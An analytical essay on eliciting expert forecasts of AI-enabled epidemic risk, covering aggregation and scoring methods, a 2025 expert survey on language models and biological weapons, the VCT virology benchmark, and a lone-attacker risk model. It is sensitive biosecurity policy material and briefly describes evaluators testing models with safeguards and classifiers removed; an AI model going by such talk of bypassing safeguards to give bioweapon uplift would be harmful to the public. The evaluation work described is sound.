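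The evidence for pooling answers is stronger than the evidence for any particular method. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested IDEA on questions about managing natural resources. Pooled answers almost always beat individual ones, and discussion improved the answers further. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that IDEA did well against prediction markets in early studies. Cooke and others have generally found that performance weights beat equal weights on calibration questions held back for testing, although critics dispute the size of the advantage.

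None of this evidence comes from catastrophes that happen less than once a century. Calibration questions are also much easier to write for cyberattacks than for epidemics. An organiser can ask cybersecurity experts how many ransomware payments a government agency recorded last quarter, which at least resembles the question she wants answered. For epidemics caused by people, the closest equivalent is the second survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which scored respondents on 12 questions on topics such as the results of the laboratory trial. The 15 most accurate respondents gave a median epidemic risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. But predicting how novices perform in a laboratory is only part of predicting epidemics, and the difference is small compared with the range of opinion. For most panels on AI misuse, IDEA with equal weights is a sensible default.

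### Rewarding honest answers

A flat fee pays respondents for taking part, however accurate their forecasts are. Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy with a scoring rule, the best known of which is the Brier score. A respondent who gives probability p receives a penalty of (p − 1)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is q, reporting p instead increases her expected penalty by (p − q)², so she does best by reporting q.

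The rule gives her very little reason to be careful about rare events. Suppose she believes the risk of an epidemic is 1.5% but writes 0.3%, and the organisers deduct $1,000 times the penalty from her fee. Her expected loss from misreporting is (0.015 − 0.003)² × $1,000, or 14 cents. If the question is scored only if a certain evaluation result occurs, and she gives that a 10% chance, the expected loss falls to about a cent and a half. She may also have to wait years to be paid.

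Reciprocal scoring lets the organisers pay forecasters as soon as the forecasting ends, without waiting for the answer. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for questions that may never have an answer. The organisers set up two panels that cannot communicate, and pay each forecaster according to how close she comes to the other panel's median. If she expects the other panel to be careful and unbiased, her best guess at its median is her own best guess at the truth. When Karger and colleagues tried the method on questions that did have answers, the forecasts were about as accurate as those made under ordinary scoring.

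Paying people to predict another panel's median penalises them for reporting what others don't know. Suppose a virologist has seen an unpublished result that makes her put the risk at 2%, but she expects the other panel's median to be 0.4%. She'll earn most by writing 0.4%, and the organisers will lose the information they recruited her for. They can reduce this problem by asking for both her own probability and her prediction of the other panel's median, and paying only for the prediction. Where her two answers differ, they can ask for her reasons.

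Organisers could instead pay for accuracy on related questions that resolve soon, such as the result of a trial already under way, but this would mainly reward effort on those questions. In any case, an expert on a misuse panel is more likely to have a stake in the answer than to be lazy. Someone who wants stricter regulation has a reason to give a high estimate, and someone who works for an AI company has a reason to give a low one. A fee of a few hundred dollars will not outweigh that. Righetti named his respondents but did not say which answers were theirs, so readers can see who was on the panel and no respondent has to defend an estimate to her employer.

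### Five answers and three averages

Suppose five respondents give these probabilities of an epidemic next year: 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median, or middle answer, is 0.3%. The mean, or ordinary average, is about 1.28%. The geometric mean, the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is about 0.27%. It averages the answers on a logarithmic scale, so an answer ten times too high and one ten times too low cancel out. The mean is more than four times the median or the geometric mean, although only one respondent gave an answer that high.

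Changing a single answer shows what each summary depends on:

| Answers | Median | Geometric mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.3% | 0.27% | 1.28% |
| Highest raised from 5% to 20% | 0.3% | 0.36% | 4.28% |
| Lowest cut from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 0.3% | 0.11% | 1.28% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answer, while the geometric mean is sensitive to very low ones. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

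The median is the best choice for describing what a typical respondent believes, preferably with the quartiles beside it. It also protects against typing errors and misreadings. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians for similar purposes. But the median can be unstable when a small panel splits into two camps, because it depends on which camp has one more member. On the pilot's fourth task, the final answers were 33%, 33%, 55%, 60% and 60%, with a median of 55% and a mean of 48%. Without one of the 60% answers, the median would have dropped to 44% and the mean only to 45%.

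An official deciding whether safeguards are worth their cost needs to know the expected harm, and the median answer is usually the wrong basis for calculating it. Suppose she thinks each of the five respondents is equally likely to have the right probability. The chance of an epidemic is then the mean of their answers. If the epidemic would kill 100,000 people, she should expect about 1,280 deaths a year, of which 1,000 come from the 5% answer. Using the median, she would expect only 300. The lowest answer adds two deaths, so it hardly matters to her whether that respondent meant 0.01% or zero.

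She might object that the five people are all estimating the same thing and that the 5% is probably a bad estimate. If their errors are independent and as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, then the geometric mean is a good guess at the truth. But five answers this far apart leave a lot of doubt, and allowing for it gives an expected probability of about 0.47%.[^] If the five share some errors, the panel contains less information than it seems to, and the figure would be higher still. So the choice between 0.47% and 1.28% depends on whether the disagreement is noise or whether one of the five has understood something that the others have missed. No formula can settle that, but the respondents' reasons might, so the organisers should ask the person who said 5% why they chose it before using the mean.

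Multiplying a published median by a death toll can therefore give a misleading estimate of expected harm. In the institute's second survey, the median risk was 0.3%, but a quarter of the respondents said 1% or more. If that quarter averaged 5%, the mean for the whole panel would be at least 1.3%, and the expected harm would be more than four times the estimate based on the median.

### Combining answers inside a model

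The choice becomes harder when respondents estimate several quantities that a model then multiplies together. One option is to combine the answers to each question separately and put the results into the model. This can go badly wrong if the same people are high on everything, as in this invented example:

| | Attacks per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
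| Expert A | 1 | 10% | $1 million | $0.1 million |
| Expert B | 10 | 50% | $10 million | $50 million |
| Average of each column | 5.5 | 30% | $5.5 million | |

Multiplying the three averages gives about $9.1 million a year. But if each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected damage is halfway between $0.1 million and $50 million, or about $25 million. Averaging each column first allows for cases where A is right about the number of attacks and B is right about the damage. Those cases are unlikely, because experts who picture a highly capable attacker will tend to give high estimates in all three columns.

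Murray, Quarks and colleagues avoid this by sampling one expert at a time. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges, calculates the yearly damage, and repeats the process many times. Each simulated result therefore uses only one expert's answers, and the mean of the results is the expected damage. For their human panel, this mean was higher than three-quarters of the simulated results, so, as with the five answers, a minority of very high values accounted for much of the expected harm.

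Sampling also solves the problem that experts asked for a best guess tend to give the single most likely value, a tendency shown in research that Murray, Quarks and colleagues cite. For damage, that value is often well below the expected value, because losses can be far larger than usual but not far below zero. The team therefore fits a curve to each expert's answers. For quantities such as damage, the curve's mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where m is the best guess and a and b are the ends of the fitted range. If the best guess for the cost of an attack is $2 million and the fitted range is $1 million to $15 million, the mean is $4 million.

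Righetti instead took the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles that each respondent gave and found the median of each percentile across respondents. This shows fairly well how uncertain a typical respondent is, but it can hide how much the respondents disagree. If three people gave ranges of 0.005% to 0.02%, 0.15% to 0.6%, and 2.5% to 10%, the combined range would be 0.15% to 0.6%, even though two of the three think the truth is almost certainly outside it. Righetti guards against this by plotting every individual range next to the medians, and some of those ranges don't overlap at all.

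Even sampling whole experts can miss the worst cases. Murray, Barrett and colleagues warn that their ranges describe the experts' uncertainty about an average, such as the average damage from a successful attack, rather than the variation between individual attacks. If one attack in a thousand does more damage than all the others together, an expert thinking about typical attacks may leave it out of her average. They recommend modelling such extreme losses separately.

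## Asking for the final risk directly: the 2025 study of language models and epidemics

A panel can also estimate the chance of the catastrophe directly, without a risk model. Bridget Williams and twelve co-authors did this for epidemics in July 2025, in what the Forecasting Research Institute called the largest study ever of expert views on language models and biological weapons. One co-author, Luca Righetti, also ran the survey on lone attackers, so the two surveys are less independent than they look. Another, Seth Donoughe, is from SecureBio, the nonprofit that created the VCT, so SecureBio helped work out what a high score on its own test would mean.

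### The panel and its question

On the panel, 27 experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity alone, and 8 in laboratory biology alone. About 21 had studied biology and 12 had studied medicine. Most of the panel could therefore judge how hard the laboratory work is, and most had thought about who might attempt it. Knowing how fast AI is improving also turned out to matter, and neither kind of expertise includes that.

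The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to an article on the website Wish Pittsburgh. Each respondent gave a baseline estimate for an epidemic in 2028, and then new estimates under thirteen scenarios about what language models could do by early 2026. In some of these a model did well on a test by itself, for example by matching the best virology team on the VCT or by giving strong answers to long-form questions about creating biological threats. The institute also asked respondents to assume that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, and then to add safeguards. The main answers from the experts were:

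| What respondents assumed | Median yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.3% |
| A model matches the top virology team on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Some of the other scenarios raised the median by a similar amount, and the superforecasters' results were much like the experts'.

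At 0.3% a year, such an epidemic would happen about once every 333 years, and at 1.5%, about once every 67 years. The study counts only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, so for someone who holds the median view, the increase of 1.2 percentage points adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. At the value per death that Righetti uses, that is a loss of about $10 billion a year.

The VCT result produced the higher of the two conditional medians, which is strange because half of all non-experts being able to make a virus would seem much more alarming than a high score on a written test. Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. The median of 46 answers is halfway between the 23rd and the 24th, so 1.25% could mean only that one expert said 1% and the next said 1.5%. Respondents may also have thought that a model that could advise on many viruses was more dangerous than one that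 helped only with influenza, or doubted that a lack of laboratory skill is what holds most attackers back.

The panel hardly distinguished between a test result and a large change in what ordinary people can do. Many respondents may have taken both as evidence that AI had become very good at biology. If so, another impressive result in biology might have produced the same 1.5% as the VCT result.

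### What the medians leave out

On the institute's main chart, a black line through each median marks its 95% confidence interval. The interval indicates how far the median might have moved with a different sample of similar experts, but a reader could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. If the 46 answers are ranked from lowest to highest, a standard method puts the ends of the interval at about the 16th and the 31st. The 15 lowest and 15 highest answers, nearly two-thirds of the panel, could be much more or less extreme without changing the interval.

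In an invented example, the middle 16 experts' answers average 0.4%, and the lowest 15 experts all say 0.01%. The panel's mean is about 0.5% if the highest 15 all say 1%, and 3.4% if they all say 10%. The chart would look the same in both cases, but an official who gave every expert equal weight would expect seven times as many deaths in the second case.

The medians also don't show how much a typical expert changed her mind. Wish Pittsburgh described the result as a fivefold increase in the average expert's estimate. The medians did rise fivefold, but the expert in the middle of one list need not be in the middle of the other. Three invented experts could produce the same medians:

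| | Baseline | Given the VCT result | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | 0.15% | 1.5 times |
| Expert B | 0.3% | 3% | 10 times |
| Expert C | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5 times |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.5 times |

Two of the three respondents think the result raises the risk by 50%, and none thinks it raises the risk fivefold. Organisers can avoid this confusion by calculating each respondent's increase and then taking the median of those increases.

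It is also unclear how well anyone can judge probabilities this small. Few people have practice telling a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.3%, and a respondent who writes one when she means the other changes the apparent effect of AI by a factor of three. The institute listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its next projects.

### What the VCT tests

Older biology benchmarks mostly test factual knowledge. SecureBio wanted to measure troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment has failed and what to do next. Researchers usually learn this from colleagues and their own failures, and little of it is in textbooks. In a typical VCT question, the test-taker reads a description of an experiment, often with a picture of the result, and has to work out what went wrong.

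SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the nonprofit collected the questions. SecureBio recruited virologists, some of them at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. Each had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. In all, 68 people submitted more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image.

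SecureBio left out general laboratory methods and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous. The test covers standard techniques that scientists use every day for harmless purposes, though an attacker could also use some of them. It therefore doesn't measure whether a model would help with the most dangerous work. Readers have to infer that from the model's performance on related tasks, which is reasonable because the same trouble with growing cells can spoil a vaccine project or a weapon.

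Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match the areas in which they considered themselves most competent. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists when SecureBio compared them on the same questions.

A score of 22% seems very low for experts working on their own specialities. SecureBio explains that each official answer is a consensus among several virologists, which one virologist working alone often fails to find. Models have read the work of thousands, so they may be better at guessing what a group of experts would agree on. A novice with a failed experiment would want that answer from an adviser, as long as the consensus is right. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which the models consistently disagreed with the official answer, so even a perfect virologist might score somewhat below 100%.

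### Matching a team

The condition in the survey was about a team, so beating individual virologists was not enough to meet it. Virologists in real laboratories ask each other for help, and a model that beats one of them working alone may still be worse than the advice they can get from colleagues. In March 2025, just after the survey closed, the funder Open Philanthropy recommended a $37,000 grant to find out how well groups do on the VCT. Comparing models with experts working together helps to put the models' abilities in context, according to Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*.

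Survey respondents had estimated that the risk would be much higher if a model could match a top team, so the researchers ran the team study to check whether one already could. The institute reports that models had passed this threshold, with o3 matching the best of five teams by April 2025.

Using the best score among five teams raises the threshold but also makes it depend more on luck. Suppose five equally good teams each answer 100 questions, with a 35% chance of getting any one right. Their scores would usually span about ten percentage points by chance alone, and the best score would average between 40% and 41%. Adding five more teams of the same skill would raise the threshold further. The average score of all the teams would have been a steadier threshold and easier for respondents to picture.

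### How the condition came true early

Most respondents had expected this only after 2030, but it happened about two months after they finished answering, nearly a year before the date they had been told to imagine. The institute thought models had probably also met the condition in another of the thirteen scenarios, which involved long-form questions on biological threats. Most experts had expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

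This forecast was badly wrong, but the respondents lacked important information. According to SecureBio, the first model to beat the median virologist on the VCT was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024. An October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored about three-quarters of the virologists. Both models were available before the survey began, but SecureBio didn't publish its results until April 2025, so respondents had to guess how well existing models did on the test. Someone who knew that a model already beat most individual virologists would be very unlikely to have predicted that AI would need five more years to match a team.

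Organisers can learn from this to run the test on current models before the survey and give everyone the scores. If they want to know how well people foresee progress without the scores, they can ask for a predicted date first, then reveal the scores and ask for the risk.

The miss also affects how much the 1.5% can be trusted. An expert on biological weapons could be poor at predicting when AI will pass a virology test and still be good at judging what would follow. But a respondent who expected the result in 2032 probably pictured the AI of 2032 when she estimated the risk. She might have imagined a system that could plan a project over several months, correct its own mistakes and guide a beginner through every step. If so, she was estimating the risk from a more dangerous model than o3, which passed without being able to do all that. For this reason among others, passing the test did not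 by itself make 1.5% the right estimate of the current risk.

### Scores in 2026

Models have improved on the VCT since o3. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% without Codex, the company's software for running models as coding agents, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. On a test of this length, that is about 33 more correct answers than o3 gave. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, as highly capable on biology benchmarks. It reports no distinct jump in ability, with some scores higher than those of earlier models and others lower.

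A score can also be low because a model refuses to answer. In an assessment of another unreleased model, SecureBio noted that Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its other biology tests, although they did very well on the questions they answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers would make these models seem to know much less biology than they did. SecureBio therefore also tests versions whose developers have removed the safeguards, when it can get them. Those versions' scores indicate what an attacker could get by bypassing the safeguards, while the public version's score is closer to what an attacker would get by simply asking.

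The VCT has stayed useful longer than most tests of its kind. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that two of the three main benchmarks it examined were largely saturated, meaning models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. The VCT was the exception, because a score of 54% still leaves room for better models to score higher.

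However, the survey's respondents estimated the risk if a model reached a single VCT threshold, and every leading model is now likely to be above it. Their answers can't be used to determine how much more dangerous a model scoring 54% is than one scoring 44%, or whether it is more dangerous at all. Since going from the level of an average virologist to that of a top team was expected to matter a great deal, the next ten points might matter too. But once a model gives better advice than anyone else the attacker could consult, his success may depend on other obstacles.

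### Reasons for a large or small increase

Whether a VCT result should raise an expert's estimate a lot depends mainly on what stops people from causing epidemics now. The case for a large increase begins with laboratory work, which often fails for reasons that the written instructions don't cover. A trained virologist would ask a colleague, which someone with a secret plan can't easily do. SecureBio argues that the VCT covers the problems people are most likely to fail on without experienced guidance. A model that can solve those problems gives a lone attacker that guidance.

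One objection is that a person must already know a good deal to ask such questions. The test provides a clear description of the experiment and a usable picture, but a beginner may not notice which detail matters. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that tutorials and the same models can bring a beginner to the point where he gets stuck. That is plausible for someone with months to spare and some scientific training, but less so for someone who can't tell that anything has gone wrong, because he won't think to ask.

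In early 2025, after the benchmark was finished, SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether a model as good as they were at such problems would speed up their research. Almost all of them expected large gains, but they all said they did not currently use language models in their work. Their habits may have changed since, but at the time their answers were a fair reason to expect a delay between a test result and its effects, for attackers as well as scientists.

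A forecast that the risk rises from 0.3% to 1.5% requires strong assumptions. The survey also counted laboratory accidents and state weapons programmes, which a model that advises beginners would hardly affect. If these account for half of the 0.3% baseline, they still contribute 0.15 percentage points after the model passes, so the risk from other attackers has to rise ninefold, from 0.15 to 1.35 points, to bring the total to 1.5%. A respondent who gives that forecast must think that a lack of laboratory knowledge stops most of the people who would otherwise cause an epidemic, that many more people would try once success looked possible, or that the same advances in AI would also make accidents and state programmes more dangerous.

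Someone who thinks most would-be attackers fail because they give up, get caught or can't obtain materials should answer much closer to the baseline, since even a perfect adviser would remove an obstacle that few attackers ever reach. The VCT can't show which view is right, and SecureBio doesn't suggest that it can. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, call it an open question how benchmark performance translates into changes in real-world risk, and make it one of the nonprofit's main subjects for 2026.

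### What safeguards would do

In the institute's most encouraging result, safeguards removed about nine-tenths of the 0.95-point increase in risk that the median expert expected if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. If AI enabled only 10% of non-experts to do so, safeguards brought the expected risk close to the baseline.

The package was demanding. According to the institute, the AI measures included protection against jailbreaking and a requirement that the most advanced models be proprietary, with closed weights. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and retrain it to answer every request, and no later law can recall it. On the biology side, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to check customers and their orders. A government that only asked AI companies to make their models refuse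 more often would adopt a small part of what the experts had assumed.

The median implies that each set of measures would have to stop about two-thirds of the added risk, if the two work independently and stop equal shares. One-third of the added risk would get past the controls on models, and a third of that would get past the screening, leaving one-ninth of 0.95 points, or about 0.1. Stopping two-thirds of determined attackers is a demanding target for a jailbreaking defence, but not an absurd one if most of them are amateurs.

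The two barriers are probably not independent, because an attacker clever enough to trick a model is more likely than others to fool a DNA company. If so, any respondents who multiplied the two effects together were too optimistic.

It is also hard to tell how much of the fall to 0.4% comes from reducing the risk that AI adds. Screening DNA orders would hinder attackers who don't use AI, so it should lower the baseline too. Suppose screening would have reduced the risk without the AI advance from 0.3% to 0.2%. AI would then still add 0.2 percentage points with all the safeguards in place, so they would have removed only about four-fifths of its contribution. That would be a large benefit, but it falls short of nearly cancelling the effect of AI.

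On the other hand, the published medians may understate how much the full package of safeguards would lower the risk. When respondents gave 1.25%, they had not been told to assume there would be no safeguards in 2028, so they had to allow for the chance that governments and companies would act by then. If a respondent who gave the median answers thought the full package had a 20% chance of being adopted, her estimate without it must have been about 1.46%, because 0.2 × 0.4% + 0.8 × 1.46% = 1.25%. Asking explicitly for the risk with safeguards and the risk without them would have given a cleaner comparison.

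The two barriers can also fail together, because a model that has lost its safeguards may help its user get round the screening of orders. SecureBio now tests for something close to this by checking whether models refuse requests to do with evading screening. Developers rely on both the model's own training to refuse and separate programs, called classifiers, that check for dangerous requests and answers. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the classifiers switched off, the model rarely refused. Versions with full production safeguards refused throughout, so the protection at that stage came almost entirely from the classifiers. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without them.

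## Asking for the parts as well as the whole: a survey on lone bioterrorists

The epidemic survey's main figures were direct estimates of total risk. For a study published by GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI policy, Righetti wrote a draft with his own estimate of each component of the risk from lone attackers. In March and April 2025, six domain experts and five superforecasters read the draft, estimated the same components, and then judged the overall risk.

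### Where the components came from

Righetti divided potential attackers into people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else, and counted only those who could afford the equipment. These counts are fairly reliable because they rest on degree statistics and wealth data, but there is much weaker evidence on how many people would want to start an epidemic. He found about two science graduates in 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one, or roughly 0.01 per million graduates a year. Americans have tried to assassinate their president at a rate of roughly 0.1 per million people a year, and he suspected that the records of biological plots were incomplete. He settled on 0.03 per million a year, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3.

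For laboratory skill, he combined estimates of how long attackers would keep trying and how likely they would be to succeed after that long. He thought only a third of attackers who worked at it for a month would last three months, and 8% would last a year. The median respondent in the epidemic survey gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months and 7% after a year. Most of the expected successes therefore come from the few who persist. AI would have to help people succeed within three to six months to raise the total much, so a three-month trial is a sensible test.

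### From the trial result to a yearly risk

In the main condition, the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus is 10 percentage points higher with AI, and AI also helps graduates write attack plans that judges rate as satisfactory. The table gives Righetti's baseline values, with an arrow wherever the condition changes them.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
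| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would not be stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Multiplying 150,000 by 20%, 67% and 0.3 per million gives a baseline of 0.0060 releases a year by biology PhDs. Science graduates add 0.0020 and others 0.0007, for a total of 0.0087, or one release every 115 years. Righetti thought that 20% of releases would cause an epidemic, so the yearly risk of an epidemic is about 0.17%. The values after the arrows raise the total to 0.069 releases a year, or one every 15 years, and the yearly risk to about 1.4%.

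His published figures are slightly lower, at 0.15% and 1.05%, because they are medians from a computer simulation that drew each quantity from a range. His detailed tables also give 26% instead of 33% in the third row, which would lower the two products to 0.16% and 1.1%.

The study labels the third row as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but elsewhere it treats the same figures as success rates, and it gives PhDs the higher rate because they have better cover. A reader who took the label literally would calculate a risk of 2.4% under the condition but would still get a baseline of 0.17%, so checking the baseline alone would not reveal the mistake.

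In the simulation, the number of people able to make a virus and avoid being stopped rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold. Biology PhDs account for about 70% of the baseline risk, and AI only doubles their success in the laboratory. Under the condition, science graduates account for most of the risk.

Much of the increase doesn't follow directly from the trial result. If only the graduates' laboratory success changed, from 1% to 11%, the product would rise from 0.17% to 0.57%. Righetti also assumed that AI would help PhDs and people without science degrees, which raises it to 0.81%. The rest, nearly half of the total increase, comes from his assumption that twice as many people outside the PhD group would try once success looked more likely, an effect that no trial measures.

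The planning result, by contrast, has no visible effect, because the third row stays the same. The 1% of graduates who can make a virus today are presumably unusually capable and good at avoiding mistakes. The 11% who could do it with AI would include many less careful people. He assumed that AI's help with planning would roughly make up for this.

### Two answers from each reviewer

The reviewers gave a quick guess at the overall risk before they reached the evidence on each component. They then worked through the draft, giving a 5th and a 95th percentile for each component and each group of attackers. A web page fitted curves to these answers, multiplied them and displayed the result. The reviewers then gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for an "all things considered" estimate, which could match that result or differ from it. To help with very small probabilities, the instructions listed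 familiar ones, such as the one-in-a-million chance of being struck by lightning in a year. Afterwards, everyone saw a summary of the group's answers and reasons and could revise their own answers.

All of them had read Righetti's figures first, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

| | Righetti | Median of the six experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Yearly risk of an epidemic** | | |
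| Baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) |
| Laboratory and planning results | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
| Virus discovery as well | 1.3% (0.17–14.6%) | 0.8% (0.09–7.2%) |
| **Expected deaths a year** | | |
| Baseline | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) |
| Laboratory and planning results | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |
| Virus discovery as well | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) | 68,000 (3,000–1.1 million) |

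The brackets show the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Across all 11 reviewers, the median risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6% under the main condition, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. "Virus discovery" means that a team of experts working with AI designs a virus that most of a panel of judges thinks would probably cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. Righetti expected this to make epidemics much deadlier but not much more frequent, so it nearly quadruples his estimate of expected deaths but raises the risk by only a quarter.

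He describes the expert reviewers' medians as similar to his own. That is fair for the estimated levels, given how wide the ranges are, but much less so for the increases. His estimate of the risk rises sevenfold, while the experts' median rises threefold. His estimate of expected deaths rises by 12,000 a year, compared with 2,000 for the experts.

The median death figures are also a poor guide to what any one expert thought. If AI triples the chance of an epidemic without making epidemics milder, expected deaths should triple too, but the median estimate of deaths rises by only 40%. As with the fivefold increase in the epidemic survey, this can happen because each row's median may come from a different person.

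As another check, Righetti looked for the closest match to his main condition in the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic survey. Respondents had raised their estimate of the risk from 0.3% to about 2%, also a roughly sevenfold increase, although they counted accidents and state programmes as well.

### When the components and the total disagree

Several reviewers gave final estimates that differed from what their components implied, though Righetti thought the formula was a good approximation overall. These differences are useful. Suppose a respondent's components imply a risk of 0.05%, but her final estimate is 0.5%. She may have thought of a kind of attack that the formula leaves out, or she may have set several components too low, a known hazard of multiplying many steps (the multiple-stage fallacy). The organisers can go through the components with her to find out.

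Asking for the components does not always give a better answer than asking for the total, though. One reviewer worried that the process would compound errors, and admitted losing track of their own views while working through it. Another could not separate success in the laboratory from success at avoiding the police, because the two were "too intertwined". Multiplying six components does not make the total more reliable if the respondent can't make sense of one of them.

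### Why the ranges keep widening

The reviewers were less certain about the consequences of a virus than about who could make one. The range between their median 5th and 95th percentiles spanned about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) for the number of people able to make a virus, two for the risk of an epidemic, and three for the expected deaths.

Multiplying two uncertain quantities does not simply multiply their ranges, because an overestimate of one can offset an underestimate of the other. If two independent quantities each have a hundredfold range and follow a log-normal curve, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, their product has a range of about 670-fold rather than 10,000-fold. The reviewers' range for the baseline risk and Righetti's range for the deaths in an epidemic were both hundredfold, and the reviewers' range for expected deaths was very close to this result,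 at 680-fold (100 to 68,000).

Better trials would therefore remove only part of the uncertainty in the final estimate. Even if a trial showed exactly how many people could make a virus, the hundredfold uncertainty about deaths would remain, along with most of the uncertainty about how many people would try.

### How the tail changes the total

A respondent who has to describe how deadly an epidemic might be also has to decide what happens beyond her 95th percentile. In the instructions, Righetti illustrated this with the epidemic described earlier, in which a 10% chance of 10 million deaths accounts for nearly all of the expected toll of 1.05 million. (He gives 1.4 million, which would be right if the middle outcome, with a 40% chance, were a million deaths instead of 100,000.) A respondent who believes this could still report it in several ways:

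| What the respondent enters | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| A log-normal range from 100,000 to 1 million | 0.4 million |
| A log-normal range from 100,000 to 10 million | 2.7 million |
| The same wider range, cut off at 10 million | 1.7 million |
| Only the worst case, a 10% chance of 10 million | 1 million |

The narrow range leaves out the worst case and gives less than half the right answer. The wider range includes it but gives two and a half times the right answer, because the curve continues past 10 million. The respondent gave epidemics of that size only a 5% chance, yet they account for about 40% of the expected deaths. Cutting off the curve brings the estimate closer, but the crude calculation in the last row is the closest.

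The two uncut curves differ by a factor of nearly seven, about as much as Righetti's main condition changes the risk. Historical data doesn't show which tail is right. Most of the sources he compared imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers this to 0.4 to 1.1 million.

His headline figures of 2,000 and 14,000 "expected deaths" are the medians of his simulated results, not the means. If the results are roughly log-normal, the ranges he reports imply that the tail makes the means about four times as high, at around 8,000 and 58,000. The condition would then add about 50,000 deaths a year, compared with the 12,000 he reports.

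### Why people moved more or less

The reviewers who expected a larger effect mostly cited motivation. One thought attempts would become more likely in every group, with the largest increase among science graduates. Another considered raising the number of people who would try, but decided this was too speculative. With Righetti's point values, including that increase raises the risk from about 0.8% to 1.4%.

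Others stressed obstacles that AI would not remove, especially the cost of materials and equipment. One reviewer did not see AI solving the technical problems for a lone attacker at all. This comes close to rejecting the condition that a trial has found AI solving many of those problems. The answer is reasonable only if the reviewer meant that success in a well-equipped laboratory would not carry over to a garage.

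Reviewers raised different objections about virus discovery. One left the forecast unchanged because a known virus already met the description. Another pointed out that a vaccine could arrive sooner if the authorities know the genetic sequence from the start.

The reviewers also disagreed about who becomes a terrorist. Four argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to turn to violence, and two argued the opposite. This disagreement affects how large AI's effect looks. If biology PhDs were no more likely to attempt an attack than science graduates, the baseline product would fall from 0.17% to about 0.06%, while the figure under the main condition would fall only from 1.4% to 1.2%. AI would then multiply the risk by 18 instead of 8, while adding almost the same number of percentage points. So two people who report very different multiples may agree about what AI would do.

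### Comparing the result with official thresholds

Righetti concludes that his main condition would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The definition covers "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. He compares that definition with the 12,000 added deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion.

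The comparison isn't quite valid, because the definition sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. Every epidemic in his study kills more than 10,000 people, so every one would be a severe harm, whether its yearly chance was 0.15% or 1.05%. If expected deaths counted, his baseline of 2,000 a year would arguably qualify too, without any new AI.

OpenAI decides when to require safeguards based on a model's capability. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives meaningful help that enables novices with basic technical training to create known threats. A trial in which AI enabled another tenth of science graduates to make influenza would be strong evidence that a model had reached this threshold, even without a risk estimate. The estimate is more useful for deciding whether the safeguards are enough. OpenAI promises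 that they will "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it is hard to judge what is sufficient without some idea of how large the risk was before them.

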